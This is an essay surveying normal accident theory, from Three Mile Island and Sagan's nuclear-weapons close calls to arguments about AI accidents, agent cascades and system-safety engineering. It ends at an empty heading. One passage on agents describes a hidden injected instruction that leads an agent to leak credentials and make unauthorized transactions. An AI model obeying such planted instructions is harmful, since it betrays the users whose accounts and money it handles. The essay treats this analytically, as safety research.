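# Normal accident theory in research on AI risk since 2016

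## Normal accident theory before its use on AI

Normal accident theory comes from the sociology of organizations and tries to explain why some hazardous technologies keep having serious accidents however carefully people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. Perrow argued that if a system's parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and the system has no slack to keep trouble from spreading, small failures will eventually combine into a large one. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's own structure, though they may be very rare. The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and since 2016 researchers have used it in arguments about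 autonomous weapons and other AI systems.

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor. Water in a closed loop ran through the core under high pressure and carried heat to the steam generators. There it boiled a separate supply of water, the feedwater, and the steam drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with a cushion of steam at the top, kept the pressure in the core loop steady. A relief valve above it could let steam out if the pressure rose too high.

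In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four if it had happened on its own.

The accident began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when the main feedwater pumps stopped. The likely trigger was a faulty valve in the polishers, the machines that purify feedwater. The valve let water in where it did not belong, and *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) reports that the staff had noticed this before but had not managed to fix it. Emergency feedwater pumps started at once, but the valves on both emergency lines were closed, probably because someone had left them that way after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown this. Nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes. By then the steam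 generators had long since boiled dry, which could take as little as two or three minutes in this Babcock & Wilcox design, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other firms' designs.

Meanwhile the pressure in the core loop had risen, the relief valve had opened and the reactor had shut itself down, all as designed. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, as valves of this type had done at least eleven times at other plants. A fourth failure, in the valve's indicator light, hid this third one from the operators. The plant had installed the light after an earlier malfunction of the same valve, but the light showed only whether a signal to close had been sent, not the valve's actual position, so the operators saw "closed" while the valve was open.

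From this point the failures interacted. Coolant poured out, the pressure fell, and water in the core began to boil. The steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even as the reactor lost water. No instrument measured the water in the core itself. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary, and the staff took a high reading in the pressurizer to mean that the core was covered. When the high-pressure injection pumps came on automatically to add water, the operators cut them back, which left the core with too little water. They had been trained to avoid "going solid", that is, letting the pressurizer fill completely, which makes pressure hard to control and can damage the plant.

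The other signs each had an innocent explanation. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had leaked for weeks and the pipe was usually hot. A hundred alarms went off within minutes, too many to be useful to the operators. A later pressure spike was so brief that the crew attributed it to a bad instrument, a reasonable conclusion because other instruments were malfunctioning. It took two hours and 22 minutes, and the arrival of fresh people, before anyone closed the backup valve and stopped the leak. More than half the core melted. The release of radioactivity was small, and the NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

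The President's Commission that investigated the accident mostly blamed the operators. Consultants to the NRC instead blamed equipment design, the presentation of information, emergency procedures and training. Perrow went further than either, writing, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the two schools of thought, quotes this line as typical of his approach. Perrow considered most of what investigators call operator error in such accidents "retrospective," so the decision to throttle the pumps became a mistake only once people knew what kind of accident this had been.

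Perrow's own evidence partly supports and partly undermines the claim that the accident was unforeseeable. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described almost the same sequence in a report that reached the NRC in 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced the same stuck valve and made the same cut in injection, and they escaped damage partly because the reactor was running at nine percent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote a memo urging a warning to every plant with this equipment, but it was still being passed between departments when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Perrow answers that utilities were sending the NRC some 2,000 event reports a year, and that nobody could have known which one mattered. He adds that the new instructions issued after the accident, to keep the injection running,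 proved dangerous at another plant within months and had to be changed back to something like the old ones. This is a good reply, but it changes the claim. At least one person had foreseen the interaction, but the industry had no way of picking that warning out from the rest, which is a problem with organizations as much as with reactors.

### Complexity, coupling and two kinds of accident

In 1981 Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing. He distinguished them in his 1984 book, and the later literature depends on that distinction.

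A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. Signs of it include parts that are close together or share a connection, feedback loops, controls that interact, and information that operators get only indirectly, as they did from the pressurizer. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. *Tight coupling* is the absence of slack. Steps cannot wait and must come in one order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise substitutes.

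Perrow plotted the two properties against each other. His chart places about two dozen activities, of which these four mark the corners:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: a break is easy to understand but impossible to contain | Nuclear plant: failures combine unexpectedly and spread at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line: a fault halfway along stays where it is | University: surprises are common, but there is time to work around them |

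A system's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow flight lanes were technically feasible.

In a *system accident*, Perrow's other name for a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody expected and that operators could not understand in time. In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected sequence, as when a dam gives way. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thought them preventable. He argued in *Accidents, Normal* that they persist because of production pressure, because investigators have an interest in blaming the lowest-ranking person available, and because the public bears much of the cost.

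This distinction makes the theory narrower than its reputation suggests. Perrow did not count the Challenger explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. Three Mile Island does not clearly qualify either. Perrow wrote that in the purest system accident no one did anything seriously wrong, but he also wrote that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. His answer was that a diligent company would eventually have had an accident too. He may be right, but we cannot conclude that from a single accident at a plant with neglected repairs.

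It is also hard to say what would count against the theory. In 1981, however, Perrow wrote that at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents had preceded Three Mile Island in the United States, and that about sixteen more should follow within five years. This forecast is hard to check because near accidents are hard to count. But the NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, and it credits the reforms that followed with improving safety, including better instruments, new operator training and resident inspectors at every plant. Perrow had dismissed the first of these reforms as useful but minor. He later allowed that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

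Perrow made a second concession after the start of 2000, when the feared cascade of computer failures did not happen. Many small systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought, and that the theory suited single, hard-wired systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, better than the loose connections between them. In support of the theory, he cited a study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker, who had found a workable measure of complexity and coupling.

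Even a system accident seldom becomes a catastrophe. After Bhopal, where between 4,000 and 10,000 people died, the US government counted 17 releases in American plants over 20 years with the same potential. None coincided with the same combination of wind, crowded housing and lack of warning. Perrow suggested that long stretches of luck are part of the reason elites keep building such systems. He advised abandoning the most dangerous ones, shrinking them, or redesigning them to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

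### Who decides, and why safeguards can backfire

Perrow argued that these systems are hard to manage well because their two defining properties demand opposite kinds of management. Tight coupling calls for centralized authority, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. Interactive complexity calls for decentralized authority, because only the people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. An organization can hardly be both centralized and decentralized at once. Perrow found that managers tended to choose centralization, which suited their taste for control, though he granted that an immediate response from the center had advantages. He thought only redesign could resolve the conflict, and that it would make the systems less efficient.

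Automation raises the same problem in another form because it shifts decisions from people to machines. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each action, *on the loop* when a person can interrupt the actions, and *out of the loop* when a person can do neither in time. *Automation bias* is the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The crew at Three Mile Island did something like this when they trusted the valve light, but they also disbelieved true readings because these did not fit what they thought was happening. More skepticism toward the instruments would have helped them question the light, but it would also have made them more likely to dismiss true readings such as the pressure spike.

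Safety devices can also cause trouble, because each one is another part that can fail, mislead operators or interact with other parts. The valve light was itself a safety improvement. An official at Babcock & Wilcox hesitated to recommend a gauge for the water level in the core, arguing that it would make other problems worse. The plant's backup system for returning cooling water to the reactor leaked, and the supervisor vented radioactive gas rather than rely on it. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* also cites Chernobyl, where the test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow argued that safeguards prevent many ordinary accidents but cannot remove the remaining risk, because that risk comes from complexity and safeguards add to it.

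### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

While Perrow's book was gaining readers, other researchers were studying organizations that seemed to refute it. According to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this work at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s, and Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied what they called *high-reliability organizations*, which run hazardous technology with very few serious errors. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) opened an article on US Navy aircraft carriers with the prevailing view that most organizations doing complex, dangerous work under tight coupling and time pressure will at some point fail spectacularly. A carrier's flight deck fits that description, yet crews launch and land aircraft on it day after day.

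Their explanation was organizational. Reliable organizations put safety first at every level, train constantly, and back up both equipment and people. They learn from small errors before large ones occur, and they build a culture in which members can act on their own without working against each other. This culture directly addresses Perrow's dilemma. An aircraft carrier is a strict hierarchy, for example, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck may halt flight operations without asking anyone. The argument was that Perrow had dismissed good organization too early and that it can make up for a great deal of complexity and coupling, though not that it would prevent every accident.

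Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear forces, a case that should have favored the high-reliability researchers. The forces had money, discipline, layers of backup and strong civilian control, and they had come through the Cold War without an accidental war or an accidental nuclear explosion. They were also complex and tightly coupled, because they had to be able to retaliate promptly under attack. Sagan reasoned that if the high-reliability researchers were right, the records should show few close calls and steady learning from each. He found little learning and many close calls that outsiders had not known about.

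Several of these incidents date from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and Sagan retells them in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), which draws on Sagan's book, that missile had been ready for its test when the alert began. Nobody had considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret a launch from a base on nuclear alert. At Malmstrom in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own authority, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher command. On October 28, the air defense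 command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The report came from a test tape that a radar operator had loaded, and officers learned this only after no explosion occurred in Tampa. The military did not change the procedures behind these incidents, and commanders repeated many of the risky operations in the alert of October 1973.

The case that best shows a safeguard becoming a hazard comes from Thule, Greenland, where the United States had an early-warning radar. Planners worried that if the radar link went dead, they could not tell a broken line from a Soviet strike, so they installed sensors to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command also wanted its own confirmation and kept a B-52 carrying thermonuclear weapons circling over the base. If the bomber had crashed on the base and a bomb had exploded, the radar, the sensors and the bomber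 would all have been destroyed at once, and every channel would have falsely confirmed an attack. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, a single cause that disables several parts of a system at once. In January 1968 a B-52 did crash, seven miles west of Thule, without a nuclear explosion. PS Audio's *Command and Control* attributes the crash to a navigator's rubber cushions, which blocked a heating vent and caught fire. Civilian officials ended the airborne alert that year, but the Strategic Air Command continued planning to fly armed bombers over the base in future crises.

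Sagan used such cases to add politics to what had been mainly a theory of structure. Large organizations, he argued, hold conflicting goals: some leaders put safety first, while others care more about output, the size of their unit or their own careers. Operators get the blame for accidents because firing one costs less than changing a procedure and spares the people above. Operators know this, so they keep incidents to themselves. Units also add backup devices for the sake of budget and autonomy, or to be seen doing something after an accident. Even the strong culture that the Berkeley researchers admired can do harm if it encourages contempt for outsiders and a habit of covering up. In the abstract of a conference paper, also called *Limits of safety*, Sagan reduces the argument to hidden common-mode failures, failures that spread quickly, and parochial interests that hinder learning.

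Perrow thought Sagan had shown that high-reliability theory was inadequate. Sagan's evidence that organizations fail to learn is strong, since people altered records and the same procedures survived one crisis and reappeared in the next. His evidence that accidents are inevitable is weaker. Each of these episodes ended without disaster, and a high-reliability researcher can fairly ask how many near misses a sound system should have. Sagan partly concedes this at the end of his book, in a passage that *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces. He writes that the military performed worse than the public knew but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected", and that the problems did not come from incompetence. The two schools also chose different cases. Normal accident researchers started from accidents and close calls, while high-reliability researchers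 started from organizations with good records. Perrow complained that investigators never examine the plants where the same conditions were present and nothing went wrong, which is true of much of the work on both sides.

Others accepted the diagnosis but were less pessimistic. *High reliability organizations* points out that the systems engineer Nancy Leveson deals with the same features of system accidents as Perrow but is more confident that people can manage them. The argument about redundancy met a similar response. When Sagan warned that hiring more guards at nuclear sites might leave them less secure, Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*. Bunn named further ways in which extra guards could backfire, and reported some evidence of such effects at American plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But he wrote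 that this showed only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

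## Theoretical arguments that AI systems will have normal accidents

The researchers who first applied normal accident theory to AI had few AI accidents to study. In 2016 few if any militaries had weapons that were autonomous in a general sense, and people mostly used machine learning for tasks such as labeling photographs and filtering spam. So the researchers argued from the properties of the technology. If AI systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, Perrow's theory implies that they will have normal accidents, even if they have had few accidents so far.

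### UNIDIR on autonomous weapons

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) made an early version of this argument in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). Governments were then meeting in Geneva, where UNIDIR is based, to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets after launch without further human intervention. The talks had mostly concerned legal responsibility for unlawful attacks. UNIDIR wanted governments to consider accidents as well, and made five observations about them.

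The argument starts from Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems. UNIDIR thought that at least some autonomous weapons would be such systems or parts of them. Some of these weapons, such as undersea craft, would also be out of contact for long periods, during which their operators could not see a fault developing.

UNIDIR next observed that machine learning adds hidden interactions. The behavior of a trained neural network depends on relationships among internal parameters that even its operators do not fully understand. Nobody could formally prove how such a network would behave, and tests could cover only some situations. Google's self-driving cars had by then driven more than two million kilometers on real roads, and the company still wanted considerably more testing. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an equivalent testing program for a weapon.

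UNIDIR then took up Sagan's point that safety competes with other goals. To preserve surprise, a commander might prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator stop a malfunctioning weapon. The commander also might not want the weapon to be too predictable, since the enemy could exploit that. War also adds an adversary who is trying to make the system fail, which Perrow's power plants did not have.

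The fourth observation was that redundancy can cause accidents. Diplomats had discussed using humans and machines as backups for each other. UNIDIR doubted this approach because automation usually leaves people with a different and often harder job, which is to watch the system and step in when it does something surprising. Aircraft autopilots had contributed to accidents even while working correctly, because pilots misunderstood what the autopilot was doing. People who trust a safeguard may also take more risks.

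UNIDIR pointed out that designers and policymakers choose how much risk to accept and how much to test, so they are partly responsible for accidents. It concluded that teaming humans with machines would not be enough to prevent accidents, and that the humans could become scapegoats for systems they could not understand. Governments could ban autonomous weapons until developers showed how they would prevent accidents, though UNIDIR thought a ban was unlikely. They could also agree on technical standards for testing and fail-safes, or at least add accidents to the agenda.

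The observations about competing goals and redundancy have the best support because they come from studies of existing organizations and cockpits. The claim that autonomous weapons will be complex and tightly coupled was a forecast, since most of these weapons did not exist at the time.

### Maas on AI in general

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) extended the argument from weapons to AI systems of all kinds. Maas, a legal researcher at Copenhagen University, drew on UNIDIR's paper and a report from the same year by the defense analyst Paul Scharre. Maas's argument has four premises.

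One argument is that AI systems are complex and opaque. Like all software, they contain bugs, by one estimate 15 to 50 per thousand lines of code. Machine learning adds to the problem because nobody can anticipate every situation a system will meet or test it in all of them. When something goes wrong, people may not know whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data, an attacker's input or something else. Maas calls this common-mode failure, which is a different problem from difficulty in tracing a cause.

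Another premise is that many AI systems are tightly coupled and fast. They work inside large networks, or in settings such as trading markets, cyberspace and battlefields, where they make and carry out decisions faster than earlier accident-prone technologies did. A human on the loop may not be able to interrupt them in time. Monitoring software and automatic shutdown devices add more parts that can fail without anyone noticing. However, this premise conflates speed with tight coupling, since a very fast program is still loosely coupled if its output sits in a queue until a person reads it.

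Maas's third premise is that the people who build and run AI have goals besides safety. Reports of apparently minor anomalies are unwelcome close to a release deadline. Companies may also withhold incident details from each other for fear of revealing how their systems work. Both habits prevent learning, and Sagan found similar problems in the nuclear forces.

The final premise is that competition makes these problems worse. Rivals act on incomplete and unreliable data, speed up their reactions and attack each other's systems, for instance by changing inputs in ways that humans can't see but that fool a neural network. In the extreme case, opposing systems could set off a flash war. Developers in a race may also release relatively untested systems even if they care about safety.

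Maas allows two exceptions. The first is for slow decisions. An algorithm trained on biased data can do real harm in criminal sentencing, but courts move slowly enough that people have a chance to notice errors before anyone acts on them. The second is for fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved wants safe operation and even rivals may share what they learn. Neither exception holds on a battlefield, so the argument is much stronger for military and cyber systems than for most civilian AI. The paper's abstract obscures this difference by calling large-scale, cascading errors in AI systems inevitable. The conclusion makes the milder claim that perfect safety may not be attainable, but that is also true of much simpler technologies.

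High-reliability organizations learn from small errors, but to do so their people must recognize them. Nuclear engineers could see that the stuck valve at Davis-Besse had been a close call. Maas also argued that for some AI applications it is unclear what a near miss would look like, so there may be few warnings before a serious accident. If so, the best-known reply to Perrow is weaker for AI than for aircraft carriers. Normal accident theory would also be harder to test, because a lack of recorded near misses would no longer be good evidence of safety.

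Maas called the paper's remedies "largely speculative." Maas suggested that regulators should not rely only on a human in the loop, who may end up as a "moral crumple zone," the researcher M. C. Elish's term for an operator who takes the blame for a system's failure. Regulators should also look for ways to reduce coupling or opacity, and limit a system's speed or autonomy when it leaves the environment its designers intended. Other proposals were to encourage organizations to share incident reports, promote variety in AI designs so that one fault does not affect every system, and support research on AI that can explain its decisions. Maas thought such changes more feasible for AI than for a nuclear plant, because software is easier to reconfigure.

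Variety is a sound remedy for common-mode failures in the proper sense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organizations, lists reliance on a single model as a cause of spreading errors, because agents with the same blind spots are worse at correcting each other. Explanations are a more doubtful remedy. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) point out that a module that explains an AI system's behavior is one more part that can fail. They recall that conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island. In their view, a system that reports only that something is wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason. They still favor explanations that are accurate enough or that the operator knows to doubt.

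### Placing AI systems on Perrow's chart

Williams and Yampolskiy wanted a way to rate particular AI systems before they fail. An analyst lists each thing the system can affect and judges how tightly coupled and how complex the connections are. A table, which they adapted from earlier work on accidents, then gives the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex interactions |
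|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

The analyst also estimates whether people could step in. This depends on the delay between the system's output and its effect, how well operators can observe the system, how attentive they are and how easily they can correct a fault. A second table combines the energy in the system with the gap between how widely people use the technology and how well they understand it, to give the likely damage and victims, from the operators to future generations.

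Williams and Yampolskiy rated the risk of system accidents for a robot vacuum cleaner, for HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and for Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into producing hate speech. Tay got the highest rating, one step above HAL's control of the life support, because social networks are both complex and tightly coupled. The rating covers the chance of a system accident, not the size of the harm. But users made Tay fail on purpose, so it is a poor example of small failures combining unexpectedly. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that the vacuum cleaner could do at most about $200 of damage by moving around a home, but added a footnote about a similar robot that became tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed help from paramedics. If analysts can miss an interaction between a household appliance and a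 sleeping person, their ratings of larger systems need wide margins of error.

Some of the advice is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend less complexity and more centralized control when the risk is medium or higher, but they also summarize Perrow as saying that centralization makes coupling tighter.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling. They rated the AI of the time as complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems then linked models together. They expected future AI to become tightly coupled as well, which would place it near nuclear plants on the chart. They noted that if self-driving cars were combined with language models, as a conference panelist had suggested, the language model would have to work with the brakes, steering and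 accelerator. To keep the coupling loose, they suggested a screen that asks a person to confirm each operation.

They also added two properties to Perrow's. *Availability* means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so a failure can start anywhere. *Incompleteness* means that models work only up to a certain accuracy and may fail on data unlike their training data. For incompleteness, they credit Alan Chan's workshop paper *Loss of Control* (2021), which had also applied the idea of normal accidents to AI and warned about poor performance on unfamiliar data. Both properties matter for safety because they make individual failures more common, but they have little to do with normal accidents, since Perrow's theory concerns how failures combine. A model that is wrong a fifth of the time may just cause many component failure accidents.

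### AI agents and the move to tight coupling

Unlike most claims in this literature, the prediction by Bianchi and colleagues can be tested against later events. When they wrote, a language model usually gave its answer to a person, who decided what to do with it. Developers have since built AI agents, which use models to plan and then act through tools, for example by running code or moving money. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control*, an online commentary on their essay, traces the change to OpenAI's decision to support plug-ins, which let its models use other companies' services.

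Later work on agents describes the kind of failure that tight coupling would lead us to expect. In an example from *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, an attacker hides an instruction in an agent's input. The agent leaks login credentials and then makes unauthorized transactions, with no pause in which a person could object. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that containment has to account for the whole network around an agent as well as the agent itself.

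Most of this work concerns cascades, but a cascade need not be a normal accident. In the cascades that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes, an agent passes on a wrong result, the next agent accepts it, and the error grows at each step. Perrow would call this a component failure accident, closer to a dam break than to Three Mile Island. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to describing interactive complexity. It attributes agents' failures to the coordination of their parts, their changing internal state and feedback from their surroundings, as well as to faulty code and model errors. The claim that agents can be tightly coupled therefore has good support, but there is less evidence that their failures combine in ways nobody could have expected.

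How far an error spreads also depends on design. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI agents, cites a study called MedSentry in which groups of agents that shared a pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralized groups absorbed local errors. The review also cites a study in which structured peer review among agents cut ethical violations by 89%. It infers that the solution to problems among agents is often more structure. *Looking Forward* (2025), on the reliability of agents, similarly recommends redundancy to isolate faults, although UNIDIR and Maas had warned that redundancy can cause accidents.

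These positions are compatible if we ask whether the backups can fail independently. A second agent that runs on a different model may catch an error that a copy of the same model could well repeat. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical model of a fleet of coding agents that all depend on one AI model. A bad update affects every agent at once, so the harm does not average out as the fleet grows. Removing the agents' permission to do destructive things, or limiting which agents have it, does help. These results follow from the mathematical model's assumptions, not from measurement, and its numbers are illustrative. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also warns about agents that resemble and trust each other too much, but calls this "strong coupling," which blurs Perrow's distinction between a lack of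 slack and a shared weakness.

Bianchi and colleagues were right that AI systems are becoming more tightly coupled. An agent that can delete files or send payments without asking belongs in the tightly coupled half of the chart. Requiring approval moves it out of that half, at least as long as the person approving its actions reads the requests instead of clicking through them out of habit. Since the same model can be loosely coupled in one company and tightly coupled in another, it makes little sense to give AI as a whole one place on the chart.

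### Whether opacity is the same as complexity

Much of the argument depends on inferring that AI systems are complex in Perrow's sense because nobody fully understands what happens inside a neural network. Proponents seldom defend this inference, which confuses a limit on what people know about one part of a system with interactive complexity, a property of how the parts affect one another. UNIDIR uses Perrow's terms even more loosely when it says that machine learning systems tend to be tightly coupled because many applications use a single, largely opaque network, since we can't infer from a network's opacity how much slack there is between it and whatever depends on it.

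Opacity and unexpected interactions can occur separately. If a hospital uses an opaque network to read X-rays and a doctor checks every result before treating anyone, a misread image is the failure of a single part, with consequences that are easy to foresee. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the opposite case, in controllers built in the 1970s and 1980s that adjusted themselves to the machinery they ran. Such a controller could work well for a long time, suddenly oscillate wildly and then settle down again. During calm periods it received too little information to estimate its settings properly, so they slowly drifted. The oscillation then supplied the information it needed to correct them. Engineers could write down every equation in these controllers, but the unexpected behavior came from the interaction between a controller that learned and the machinery it controlled, and it appeared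 only in real use.

Opaque models certainly show one of Perrow's signs of complexity, which is that operators get information only indirectly. Bianchi and colleagues add the example of machine translation, where older systems worked in stages and engineers could check the output of each stage. A single network now does the whole job, so there are fewer visible parts but also fewer places to catch an error. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that treating a large model as one component only hides the many components, inputs and human decisions that went into it.

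This shows that opacity can make a complex system harder to diagnose, but not that every opaque system is complex. A convincing application of Perrow's theory would name the parts of a particular deployment, including the people, and explain how their failures could combine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly want arguments about catastrophe to give separate evidence for the first failure, its spread and the breakdown of each safeguard, because support for one step does not establish the others.

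### Whether "inevitable" can be refuted

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) sums up Perrow's conclusion as "structural inevitability," and Bianchi and colleagues write that it is only a matter of time before AI has a normal accident. Simple probability shows that anyone who makes such a claim commits to little.

Let *p* be the chance of a serious accident in one trial, which might be a year of operation or a single task. If *p* stays the same and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one accident in *n* trials is

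P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the probability of an accident, *p*, is one in 10,000 per year of operation. The probability of at least one accident, P, is then about 10% after 1,000 years of operation, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. A thousand machines would reach 30,000 years of operation in three decades. For any *p* above zero, P approaches 100% as the number of years of operation, *n*, grows. An accident is therefore "inevitable over a long enough time" for a dam or an assembly line as much as for a nuclear plant, regardless of their complexity or coupling.

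An accident-free record cannot refute the claim either. If *n* trials pass without an accident, the 95% upper bound on *p*, the probability of an accident per trial, is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large *n* this is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 accident-free years of operation, the upper bound is about 0.003 per year, or one accident in 333 years. If the true figure were that high, the chance of an accident in the next 1,000 years would be 95%. If it were one in a million, the chance would be about 0.1%. The record is consistent with both figures, so someone who expects an accident can always reply that we have not waited long enough. Someone who thinks accidents are very unlikely would also struggle to prove it, because showing that *p* is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free years.

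AI systems can accumulate trials quickly, which provides evidence about their safety sooner but also creates more opportunities for accidents. If an agent completes a million tasks without a serious accident, the upper bound on its rate of serious accidents is three per million tasks. If people then give it 100 million tasks, that record is still compatible with about 300 serious accidents. The formulas also assume that the trials are independent and alike. A thousand copies of one model with the same flaw do not amount to a thousand independent tests, and a new version of the model makes the old record less relevant.

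Samir Shrivastava and two colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy rely on, concluded that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes," since the expected wait for an accident may be longer than the life of the system. They proposed that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers were describing different periods in an organization's life. A well-run organization can keep *p* very low for years, but its staff gradually depart from the written procedures to save effort, which loosens the coupling between the parts of the organization. When an emergency then requires close coordination, nobody is ready for it, and a normal accident follows. If they are right, *p* rises over time, and a long safe record may contribute to an accident by encouraging complacency.

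Evidence could refute Perrow's claim that systems with more complexity and tighter coupling have more system accidents than others with equally good management. To test this on AI, researchers would have to rate deployments in advance, measure how much people use each one, and classify the accidents without seeing the ratings. Williams and Yampolskiy developed ratings that could be a starting point, but they tried them on only three examples, one of them fictional, and did not compare the ratings with accident rates. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that AI will have normal accidents is a plausible warning about design, but it gives no basis for predicting when or how often such accidents will happen.

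### The system-safety objection

System safety engineers agree with Perrow that accidents come from whole systems, but deny that we have to accept them. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this tradition to AI, drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson. Her first lesson is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A system can do harm even when every part works as specified, and a part can fail without hurting anyone. Perrow's definition of a normal accident starts with several failures, whereas Leveson holds that an accident can happen without any.

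Dobbe illustrates this with a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. American investigators found that the system could not identify a crossing truck and that Tesla had not designed it to do so. The design also let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. On this account, nothing had broken, but the system lacked constraints, such as a rule that confines the automation to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard.

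In this approach, designers first decide which states the system must never enter, then find ways to prevent them. Whoever controls the system, human or machine, needs a goal, the means to act, feedback about what is happening and an accurate model of the process. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong, as at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the level in the pressurizer. Perrow thought that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that combination of failures. A system-safety engineer would reply that designers didn't need to foresee it, only to decide that the core must never be uncovered and make sure that operators would know if it was.

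This is the best answer to the claim that accidents are inevitable, because a list of forbidden states can be short even when there are endless ways to reach them. But it is harder to apply to AI than to a reactor. Dobbe concedes that it is notoriously difficult to build constraints into the training of a learned model, and so relies heavily on fail-safes and rules around the model. An agent with access to a company's email, code and bank account has many more harmful states than a reactor core, and some of them, such as having sent a customer a misleading message, are hard to define. It is also easier to claim in hindsight that the method would have worked. Dobbe thinks a proper analysis would "naturally" have identified the danger in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk classification system played a part and more than 26,000 families were falsely accused of fraud.

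Kroll and colleagues make a different argument against the idea of unforeseeable accidents. They examine disasters including Chernobyl, Bhopal, Challenger and Three Mile Island, and argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act, for organizational, political and economic reasons. This is a problem for the work on AI, which often uses such disasters to support Perrow's theory. UNIDIR cites Chernobyl, the two lost space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Maas cites the shuttles, and Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl happened very much as Perrow had outlined. Perrow himself did not count Challenger or Chernobyl as system accidents. If most disasters happen because people do not act on known hazards, then the most urgent task for AI developers is to make sure that someone acts on warnings, and theories of complexity matter less.

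The two schools can still be useful together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Perrow's theory to identify risks that do not follow a simple chain of causes. For those risks it recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from Leveson's school.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on accidents

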